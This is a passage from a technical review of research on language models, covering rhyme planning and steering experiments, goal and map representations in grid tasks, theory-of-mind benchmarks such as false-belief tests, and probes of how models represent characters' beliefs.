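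If one blended pair $(\bar x,\bar y)$ replaces the examples, the answer becomes $\bar y\,(\bar x^\top x)$, a multiple of the same vector $\bar y$ for every query. A single task vector should therefore fail on mappings whose outputs point in many independent directions, and the paper confirms such failures in pretrained models. This limit probably doesn't apply to finding opposites, because the model already learned opposites in training and the vector only has to select a mapping that the later layers can carry out.

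### A rhyme chosen in advance

The other line of research concerns planning, in which a model represents a word before writing it and this representation affects the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To test whether the model wrote the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, the researchers trained a substitute for its MLP layers. The substitute was made of 30 million features, few of them active at once, and the researchers traced which ones contributed to the output "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

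Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write about "a powerful habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features for comparisons, so they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers suppressed both rhymes and injected a feature for "green", the final word changed only when they did so at the line break.

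The researchers also injected the model's feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote about "the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The injected word usually breaks the rhyme, so the feature must have determined the ending rather than the poem's first line.

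Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say they chose their case studies from those where the method succeeded, and that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The rhyming couplet's heading includes the goal of rhyming, but the goal of ending the second line in "rabbit" is unstated. For a base model, choosing that word in advance would amount to predicting how the writer will end the line. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also had post-training, so this experiment can't show whether next-token prediction alone was enough to produce the plan.

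### How common planning is

Whether a pretrained language model counts as planning depends on the test. Linear probes on the middle layers of GPT-J can predict two or three tokens ahead, which *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) treats as proof of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a probe could also predict many future tokens of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though producing that sequence requires no planning.

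They instead set two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes a particular word to appear later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this alone would not be backward planning.

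Hanna and Ameisen applied the causal part of this test to an earlier claim about stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, so the information the probe detected played at most a small part in determining the choice.

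Their simplest test of planning was the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on whether the noun after it will be "accountant" or "bookkeeper". They tested Alibaba's post-trained Qwen-3 models. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

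In these cases, features for the planned noun were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely. In models that had got the article wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the noun features work largely through other features that promote "an".

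Smaller models failed to plan even when they could work out the answer. Given text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they continued with "are 1 dog", which has the right number but the wrong verb. They calculated the number too late for it to affect the verb.

Next-token training rewards this kind of planning directly, because the article is itself a token to predict. The nouns in Hanna and Ameisen's test take "an" 23% of the time. A model that predicted the article only from these frequencies would have an average loss of 0.78 bits per article, and anticipating the noun would remove almost all of that loss. What Rofin and colleagues call direct learning would be enough to produce this planning.

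Rhyme is harder, since many lines can lead to the same word. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme and activated those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words they wrote before it made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

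The exceptions were short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", and activating such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a suitable lead-in. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of attempts produced coherent text that contained the intended word and led up to it.

### The line break and the word before it

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found more planning in a wider survey of 23 models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and were tested in both base and post-trained versions where available. The method needs no learned features. Its steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on first lines that end in one rhyme and its average activations on first lines that end in another. Karvonen's skill vector for chess is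 also a difference between two averages. The researchers added 1.5 times the steering vector at one token of a new line.

In one example without steering, Gemma 2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they rhymed without steering.

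To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply a new last word. Even with no rhyme to match, a model tends to complete a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word like "trick". In every model, the new word fit the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering showed a similar bias towards the rhyme they had been steered towards.

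This conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's result, at least for Qwen-3, but their test was harder to pass. Maar and colleagues looked for any bias above chance in a line without its partner. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model and tested whether the steered line helped it reach the new rhyme better than the original line did. A weak bias could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but this could simply change the model's representation of the word it has to rhyme with, much as replacing "wing" with "light" in the text would. A model could respond to such a change and still choose the rhyme at the last moment. Steering at the line break is more informative, because no part of the rhyming word appears there. It had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

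Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the line break more closely in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes at the line break could predict the rhyming word, especially in larger models, but in ordinary text, probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did. When they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B often followed the new rhyme. It did so in 67% of completions when they replaced the activations at every layer, compared with at most 7% in the other models.

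In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads carry nearly all of it, and replacing the information they bring from the rhyming word produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. The other models kept using information from the rhyming word itself as they generated text. Their line breaks contained information about the rhyme that later computation barely used, much like the information Laubrock's probes found in base models.

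Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such effect while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B did in tests by Maar and colleagues. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for their interventions, and they do not report whether the models were base or post-trained.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, also redirected a rhyme in a study of two small base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 0.46, but only at the last token before the rhyme. The word is the next token at that point, so the result is not evidence of planning far ahead. Jacopin reports in a later revision that the line break had no causal effect in either model.

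### A map, or only what the goal requires

Planning towards a goal needs some record of the world, but it may not need all of it. Someone who wants a key from a drawer can ignore the apples on the table. Reinforcement learning researchers call this state abstraction. A record of the world can safely merge two states $s$ and $s'$, if the only concern is the goal, when every action $a$ is equally good in both:

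$$Q^*(s,a)=Q^*(s',a)\quad\text{for all } a$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest total reward available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Predicting everything that happens next requires more detail than predicting $Q^*$, because the apples may roll off the table even when this doesn't affect the reward.

In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), Li, Cao and Cheung used this distinction to probe language models as they moved objects between containers to reach a stated goal. Fine-tuning on the task strengthened the models' tendency to represent what mattered for the goal rather than the full state of the world. More advanced pretraining had a similar effect, so the tendency doesn't depend on fine-tuning alone, although models with different pretraining also differ in many other ways. Because the prompt stated the goal, the study can't show that a base model infers a hidden one.

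The same limit applies to the grid experiment of Arghal and colleagues, which adds detail about how a model represents a stated goal. GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained reasoning model from OpenAI, has to reach a marked square on a grid. The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe identified 39% of cells correctly, and a more flexible probe identified 76%.

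The decoded maps showed the rough positions of the agent and the goal, usually within two squares even on the largest grids, but few details of the walls. The prompt contained the whole map, with one token per cell, so the probes may partly have reconstructed a copy of the input.

The model's moves fit the decoded maps only moderately well. On average, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map, fewer than on the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that many apparent failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some wrong moves would look right on any inaccurate map, so the 58% needs to be compared with the figure for unrelated maps.

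They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five 7.3%. After the model reasoned, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but the decoder predicted sequences of five or more moves better from the activations before reasoning. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The activations seem to shift from a broad picture of the grid towards the next move, as one would expect if the model drops details it no longer needs.

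The decoder got five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among four directions. But a decoder that could read only the goal's rough direction could often narrow each move to two options. It would then get five moves right about 3% of the time, and more often if the model tended to continue in straight lines. Most of the apparent long-range plan could therefore be information about the goal's rough direction, like the taxi network's compass.

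Interventions gave little evidence of a map or a plan at the tokens the researchers had probed. Replacing activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers replaced them at every layer at once, and only at the tokens of the grid or just before the answer.

In grids where the agent needed a key to open a door, it always picked up the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but 75% of the agent's mistaken moves still went towards it. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. If the model learned this habit from texts about games, then other people's goals influenced how it pursued its own instructions. Arghal and colleagues did not test the base model to find out whether the habit came from those texts.

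### Base models and their post-trained versions

Three studies compared the two kinds of model directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested base versions of Qwen-3 in a follow-up to their main experiments. Nainani, Watts and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma 2 2B on short programming problems in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They counted a solution as planned if an internal feature promoted a later token and suppressing that feature changed both the next token and the path to the later one.

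| Test | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "an" before a planned noun (Hanna and Ameisen) | Slightly better from 1.7 billion parameters up | Slightly worse |
| Choosing "is" before a planned "1" (Hanna and Ameisen) | Poor at every size | Reliable in the larger models |
| Rhyming and planning for rhymes (Maar and colleagues) | Weaker, but present | Stronger |
| Programs that the post-trained model planned (Nainani and colleagues) | 7 of 13 solved | 13 of 13 solved |
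| Programs that it wrote without planning (Nainani and colleagues) | 11 of 11 solved | 11 of 11 solved |

Hanna and Ameisen attribute the mixed results for "an" and "is" to the data. Nouns with articles are common in ordinary text, whereas post-training emphasizes arithmetic. The base models could do the subtraction too, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb. Post-training evidently helped the models compute the answer early enough to choose the right verb.

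The programming results need careful interpretation because Nainani and colleagues selected only problems that the post-trained model solves, which was bound to make the base model look worse. The planned problems may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to planning. Their analysis of individual cases is more informative. In one, the task was to compute a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), for which the correct formula contains the factor $n+2$. Features in both models promoted the "2" before either model wrote the first opening bracket. The base model also had features for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed those features, the base model wrote the correct formula.

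This supports their conclusion that post-training mostly improves the choice among plans that a base model can already form. It also fits the rhyming results. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, the line break controls the rhyme in both the base and post-trained versions, so the mechanism in those models came from pretraining. Gemma 2 2B, which planned some programs, showed no sign of having planned the rhyme when it completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". That test used the post-trained version, so post-training doesn't guarantee planning either.

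Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining might produce only weak planning because of teacher forcing. A model that fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a" instead of "an" still continues from the correct text. Reinforcement learning on a model's own writing would make it continue from its mistakes, which could add pressure to plan. None of these comparisons isolates that effect, because post-training changes the data as well as the objective, and current base models may already have been trained on instructions and worked solutions.

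Next-token prediction alone can therefore produce the task vectors in GPT-J, some planning of grammatical articles and code, and the rhyme mechanism in the two Gemma base models. We don't yet know whether it alone can produce the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku or the maps in GPT-OSS-20B, because nobody has run those tests on the corresponding base models. The plans that researchers have confirmed by intervention in base models, such as the next noun, a rhyme or a number later in a formula, are much narrower than the purpose behind a whole document.

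## Theory-of-mind tests: what models answer

People act on what they believe as well as what they want. A shopper with a drawer full of candles may buy more because she thinks she has run out. Psychologists have long tested whether children can take such mistaken beliefs into account, and researchers now give similar tests to language models. The tests use only a model's answers, so they can be given to models whose activations outsiders can't examine, but they provide no direct evidence of what happens inside the model.

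### Sally, Anne and the marble

In one false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test in 1983. According to Keller and Eisenmann, children develop a theory of mind between the ages of four and six.

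The test needs a control story in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by always naming the place where the object started.

Inferring beliefs and inferring goals are parts of the same problem. Let $g$ be Sally's goal, $b$ her beliefs, $s$ what she has seen and $a$ what she does. If her goal doesn't depend on what she has seen, then

$$p(g,b\mid a,s)\;\propto\;p(a\mid g,b)\;p(b\mid s)\;p(g)$$

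In the false-belief task, Sally's goal is obviously to get her marble. The reader has to work out $b$ from $s$ and then predict $a$. With the agents that visited coloured squares, the network saw the actions and had to infer the goal, but the agents had no false beliefs. When both goal and belief are unknown, the same action can have several explanations. If Sally opens the box, she may have heard about the move, or she may want something else in it. A model could therefore do well on false-belief tasks and still be poor at inferring goals.

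### Early results and small alterations

In a study that first appeared in 2023, Michal Kosinski compared 11 language models with children on two kinds of false-belief task (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). One kind followed the Sally-Anne plot, and the other involved a container whose contents didn't match its label. To prevent the models from relying on memorized tests, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of training, a claim that *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls "much-debated".

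Tomer Ullman responded in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test, but in many of the altered stories it still attributed the false belief to the character.

Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and people a wide range of tests. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, and outperformed them on irony. But many of the tests came from earlier publications and were probably in GPT-4's training data. On a set of tests that Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

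Models' failures on Ullman's altered tests also have another possible explanation. Pi and colleagues (2025) found that models often failed to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated such implications explicitly. A model that makes this error may be able to represent beliefs but lack some knowledge of what people can see.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had post-training, so their results can't tell us whether next-token prediction alone would have been enough.

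### Stories designed to defeat a model

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built a program that searches for stories a particular model gets wrong. Characters can enter and leave rooms, move or alter objects, and tell each other things. They can also watch in secret or miss an event because they are distracted. The program records what everyone believes after each event, so it knows the correct answers. It extends stories three events at a time and prefers those with a low value of

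$$f(s)=g(s)+h(s)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the share of questions about story $s$ that the model answers correctly, and $h(s)$ is lower when the story is more likely to end up with the required number of characters and events.

GPT-4o's accuracy on its worst of 18 story types was 9%, and Llama-3.1-70B's was 0%. In a random sample of all the stories built to make it fail, GPT-4o answered 61% of belief questions correctly, and Llama answered 57% correctly on its own set. These figures still underestimate how well the models would do on ordinary stories, because the search selects stories that the models tend to get wrong. The stories were also hard for models they didn't target. GPT-4o scored 68% on the ones built to make Llama fail.

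Many of the errors had little to do with understanding other minds. About half the questions have the same answer whichever character they ask about, so a model can answer them just by following the events. GPT-4o answered only 37% of these questions correctly, compared with 58% of those on which the characters' beliefs differ.

Sclar and colleagues also suggest why next-token training may teach this skill poorly. When they generated stories at random, at least 78% contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. They suspect that the same is true of much ordinary text, such as news articles. If so, a model that assumes everyone knows the facts would predict most text well, and learning to track separate beliefs would lower its loss only slightly. Similarly, for the networks trained on mixtures of Othello games, tracking a board that almost never affected the next move would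 have lowered the loss only slightly.

Training on suitable stories helped on some benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on about 80,000 questions about such stories improved from 68% to 95% on an older false-belief benchmark. It gained only six points on another and did not improve on a third, which uses long conversations.

### A study that includes base models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models, about half of them base models. The models came from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5). In one of the passages, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks, and while he is gone, Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the model's probabilities for the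 two places:

$$\text{log odds}=\log\frac{p(\text{garage})}{p(\text{fridge})}$$

The log odds should be positive if David was away and negative if he saw Marta move the wine. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction or answer a question, so the test works equally well for base models.

A study published in 2023 used 12 newly written stories of this kind, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differed in whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence described a belief ("thinks") or an action ("looks for"), and which place the passage mentioned first and last. Each place appeared twice. A model therefore couldn't pass by naming the place mentioned first, last or most often.

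In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended significantly on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one passage.

The models that scored 74.5% included the base version of OLMo 2 13B and versions that had been through instruction tuning (post-training to follow instructions). Across all 41 models, neither instruction tuning nor the amount of training text had a significant effect on accuracy. Model size did, with a tenfold increase in parameters adding about eight percentage points. When the researchers rephrased the passages as questions for the instruction-tuned models, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve.

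This is good evidence that next-token training can make a model's predictions depend on what a character knows, even when the text doesn't state it. The study may underestimate how many models have this ability, because 12 stories are too few to detect a small effect reliably.

Trott and colleagues also asked whether the statistics of text could account for people's answers. For every model, knowing whether the character saw the move improved predictions of people's answers beyond what the model's log odds could predict, so the log odds did not capture everything that influenced people. The models could account for a subtler effect, though. Both people and models named the original place more often after "David thinks" than after "David looks for", and the size of this effect in people was in the middle of the range for models.

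The researchers suggest that "thinks" often comes before something doubtful or false, and that a model can learn this from patterns of words. A reader may have to build a picture of the situation to work out what David knows. But the gap between models and people shows only what these models learned from text, and a better model might learn more from the same text.

The main 41 models had at most 32 billion parameters. A further test covered seven larger models, including base versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but the best scored 73.4%. Every passage had the same basic plot. Some of the models came out after the 2023 study, so their training data could have included its passages.

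### More recent models

Most studies published in 2026 tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may do better than the results below.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which can write out their reasoning before answering. The models passed every standard Sally-Anne test. On the harder version, which asks what one character thinks another believes, only Grok 3 mini made a mistake.

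The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the published ones were in the training data. The models now handled most of the alterations, but they still failed almost completely on two kinds. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. The flower was on the chest, not inside it, so Adu should see that it is gone when he returns. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look for the flower on the chest. None of the models scored any points on this kind of alteration.

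Written reasoning made Claude more reliable on the altered stories. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for reasoning. On one of its three benchmarks, reasoning models did worse than comparable models without reasoning in every comparison. On another, with questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% with the least reasoning and 69% with the most.

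Part of this effect may come from a limit on answer length. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek R1's errors on the nested questions were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so the limit may have cut off many of the wrong answers. A smaller Qwen model improved from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which fits this explanation.

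*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a model can correctly predict someone's mental state but fail to act on that prediction. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adapting the program of Sclar and colleagues. A model had to make characters hold certain beliefs by directing them between rooms and moving objects. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that the marble is in the basket, the model has to send her away before moving the marble.

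In tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to outperform people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 48% of these tasks, although it answered every question correctly in 81% of the matching question-and-answer tests. GPT-5's two scores were nearly the same. The people were paid volunteers who had passed two simple practice tasks and used a visual interface, so the comparison with models is only approximate.

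### Inferring what someone wants

Few of these tests include questions about desires or intentions, which are closer to the hidden goals in the earlier experiments. An exception is MMToM-QA, a benchmark of 600 questions about people looking for things at home. Some are about where a person believes an object is, and others are about what the person is looking for. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, report separate scores for the two kinds of question. They also tested a setup in which the model translated the story into a list of simple actions, and a program worked out the state of the world after each one and returned the results to the model.

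| Model | Beliefs | Goals | Beliefs, with program | Goals, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 51.5% | 92.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 43.5% | 91.0% | 85.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 70.6% | 42.0% | 80.3% | 68.7% |

Without help, all three models were much worse at inferring goals than beliefs. Inferring a goal requires considering everything the person did, including what they ignored. In one story, Karen opens the fridge and then the microwave, where she sees some chips but doesn't take them. GPT-4o answered that she was looking for chips, even though leaving them there suggests she wanted something else.

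The program greatly improved the goal scores, even though the models still had to infer the goal from the list of events. This suggests that the models could relate actions to goals, but not reliably in a long story. Yi and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mostly test how well models keep track of events. That conclusion is less secure for questions about beliefs, because the program also records what each person has seen, which is a large part of working out what they believe.

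De Haan and colleagues used a different test of intentions, called Strange Stories, which asks why a character said something. The models were nearly perfect, with a few errors on sarcasm and double bluffs. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen knocks over a packet of flour, which goes everywhere. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess. The remark could be sincere, if the father falsely believes the kitchen is clean, or sarcastic, if he has seen the flour. To decide which, a reader has to judge how likely he is to overlook a floor covered in flour.

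### Games against an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in games where predicting an opponent is an advantage. "Mentalization" here means inferring others' beliefs and intentions and using those inferences to guide one's own choices.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices and to how the player was likely to respond to the program's choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that wasn't significant. Other models did much worse without special prompting. GPT-4.1, for example, shirked in 95% of rounds and earned 0.371.

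Prompting GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing raised its earnings to 0.556. But better predictions can't explain all such gains. DeepSeek's earnings rose from 0.359 to 0.502 with this prompt, although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini also earned more while predicting worse than chance. The prompt made the models vary their choices, which is probably enough to earn more against an opponent that exploits repetition.

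The researchers also fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the choices. The model that best fitted both people and GPT-5 was of a player who considers how their own moves will influence the opponent. Simulations of this model closely matched how often people switched between working and shirking (48% of rounds simulated, 46% actual). The match was worse for GPT-5 (43% simulated, 53% actual), so it may have used a different strategy.

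In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 outscored people against opponents at all three levels of sophistication. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell. This shows skill at predicting and exploiting an opponent's behaviour. But the opponents were programs with fixed rules, so a player could win by working out the rule without attributing beliefs to them. The same ambiguity arose in the corridor, where a network could predict the agent perfectly by counting steps.

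### Whether the tests are valid for models

New stories reduce the risk that a model has memorized the answers, but don't remove it if the plot stays the same. Familiarity with a test can also lower a score. Claude identified the flower story as a standard test and gave the standard answer, which was wrong.

Another objection is that psychologists designed these tests for children. A four-year-old has few ways to pass the Sally-Anne test without working out what Sally believes, while a language model has probably read many versions of the story and explanations of it. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that the task may measure different things in people and models, and that some psychologists doubt it measures theory of mind well even in people. A model could also pass using a more general ability. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using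 Domain-General Mechanisms*, found evidence of one that detects when any representation, such as an outdated photograph, differs from the current state of the world.

People make mistakes on these tests too. About one in six participants in Trott and colleagues' study gave the wrong answer about a fairly simple story. People's own knowledge can also bias their judgement of what someone else believes, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no such bias in an experiment reported in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

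This is a good reason not to treat a single error as proof that a model lacks theory of mind, but it doesn't explain the errors on altered stories. Researchers would have to give the same stories to people to find out whether the alterations are trivial, and De Haan and colleagues report no human scores for theirs. Such comparisons are uncommon in the field. Of the studies covered in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 17, or about 35%, compared models with people on the same task.

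How errors vary may be more informative than their number. Slater and colleagues set the same tasks in five places, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. The setting doesn't affect who knows what, so it should make no difference to success. In the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 had a higher average success rate than people, but its rate varied about twice as much between settings (a standard deviation of about four percentage points, compared with two).

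## Theory-of-mind tests: what happens inside the model

A model's answers alone can't show whether it worked out what a character believes or recognized a familiar plot, so researchers have also looked for representations of characters' beliefs in the model's activations as it processes false-belief stories.

### Separating a character's belief from the facts

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories, each paired with a statement. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The statement might be "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, then trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true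 and whether Noor would believe it.

Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but were more than 80% accurate on a small group in the middle layers.

The second label, whether Noor believes the statement, is hard to decode because it depends on a combination of two facts. She believes the statement if she saw the swap and the statement is true, or if she missed the swap and the statement is false. If a head recorded these two facts separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if they are equally common. The best heads exceed 75%, so they seem to combine the two facts, but the margin is modest and these heads were selected from many.

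To find out whether this information affects answers, Zhu and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish all four combinations. They took its direction $\theta_h$ for "Noor believes it, but it is false" and added it to the output $x_h$ of each of the most informative heads:

$$x_h\leftarrow x_h+\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The table shows accuracy on questions about the character's belief. The last column is the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

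| Model and direction added | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, character's belief alone | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, believed but false | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, believed but false | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column, the share of stories a model answered correctly in both versions, matters most. A push that made a model treat every character as mistaken would raise its score when the character missed the change and lower it when the character saw the change. DeepSeek's results fit that pattern, and its share of stories correct in both versions barely changed. Mistral's share nearly doubled, so the push must have helped it distinguish the two versions.

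The same direction also helped Mistral with related questions. When the character had missed the change, accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on questions about what the character would do next, and from 22% to 38% on questions about what the character must believe, given their actions. But accuracy on the second kind of question fell from 91% to 73% when the character had seen the change.

### Size, tuning and wording

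Both models in that study had been post-trained. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) applied similar probes to the residual streams of both base and post-trained models, using Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. The probes read characters' beliefs more accurately in larger models, and fine-tuning improved accuracy further.

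A larger model also gives a probe more numbers, so the probe might memorize its training examples. To check this, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to the few directions with the most variation, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. A later version of the study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), added control tasks and concluded that the belief representations did not come from accidental correlations.

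The effect of fine-tuning has at least two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may teach a model to represent beliefs better, or it may make the model more likely to assess a statement that follows a story. A base model may not need to assess the statement from Noor's point of view to predict the next token.

The researchers also varied the prompt in four ways. Adding ten random tokens or a belief statement from another story should have made the task harder. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, or stating what the character believed at first, should have helped. Probe accuracy was sensitive to the wording, even when the change should have helped. An explicit reminder of what Noor believed earlier would not confuse a person who had worked out what she believes now.

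Bortoletto and colleagues also improved models' answers without a trained probe. They took the difference between average activations on contrasting examples and added it to the models' activations. A model can therefore contain usable information about beliefs and still give the wrong answer. These experiments don't show how a model gets from the story to the answer.

### The lookback mechanism

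In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and ran further tests on two other post-trained models. Their stories follow a fixed pattern. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model could carry the word "coffee" forward as soon as it reads it. Instead, it leaves the word where it is and stores a kind of address beside it, which a later token can use to find it. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. It works in four steps:

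1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors for the characters and objects contain tags for their order. Bob and the bottle have "first" tags, and Carla and the cup have "second" tags.
2. Attention copies these tags to the drinks. By layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains the tags for Carla and the cup, along with a tag marking coffee as the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention copies their tags to the last token. There they act as a pointer, which matches the address stored at "coffee" and retrieves the tag "second drink".
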